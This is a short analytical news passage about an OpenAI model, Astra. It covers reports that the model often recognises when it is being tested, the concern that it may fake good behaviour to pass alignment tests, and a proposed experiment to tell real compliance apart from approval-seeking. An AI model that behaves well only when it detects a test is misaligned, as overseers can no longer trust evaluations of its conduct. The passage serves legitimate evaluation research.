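Astra also often recognises tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1 per cent of samples when the model was reasoning at length. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to be well behaved to pass OpenAI's alignment tests.

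OpenAI also has some encouraging results. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This would happen if Astra had come to care more about staying within its authorised limits, but also if it wanted approval and had become better at working out when someone was checking.

The awareness figure isn't evidence for either explanation, because a model can notice a test and still behave as it would have anyway. OpenAI could distinguish between them by giving two copies of Astra opposite beliefs about what its graders reward and comparing how often each oversteps its limits.
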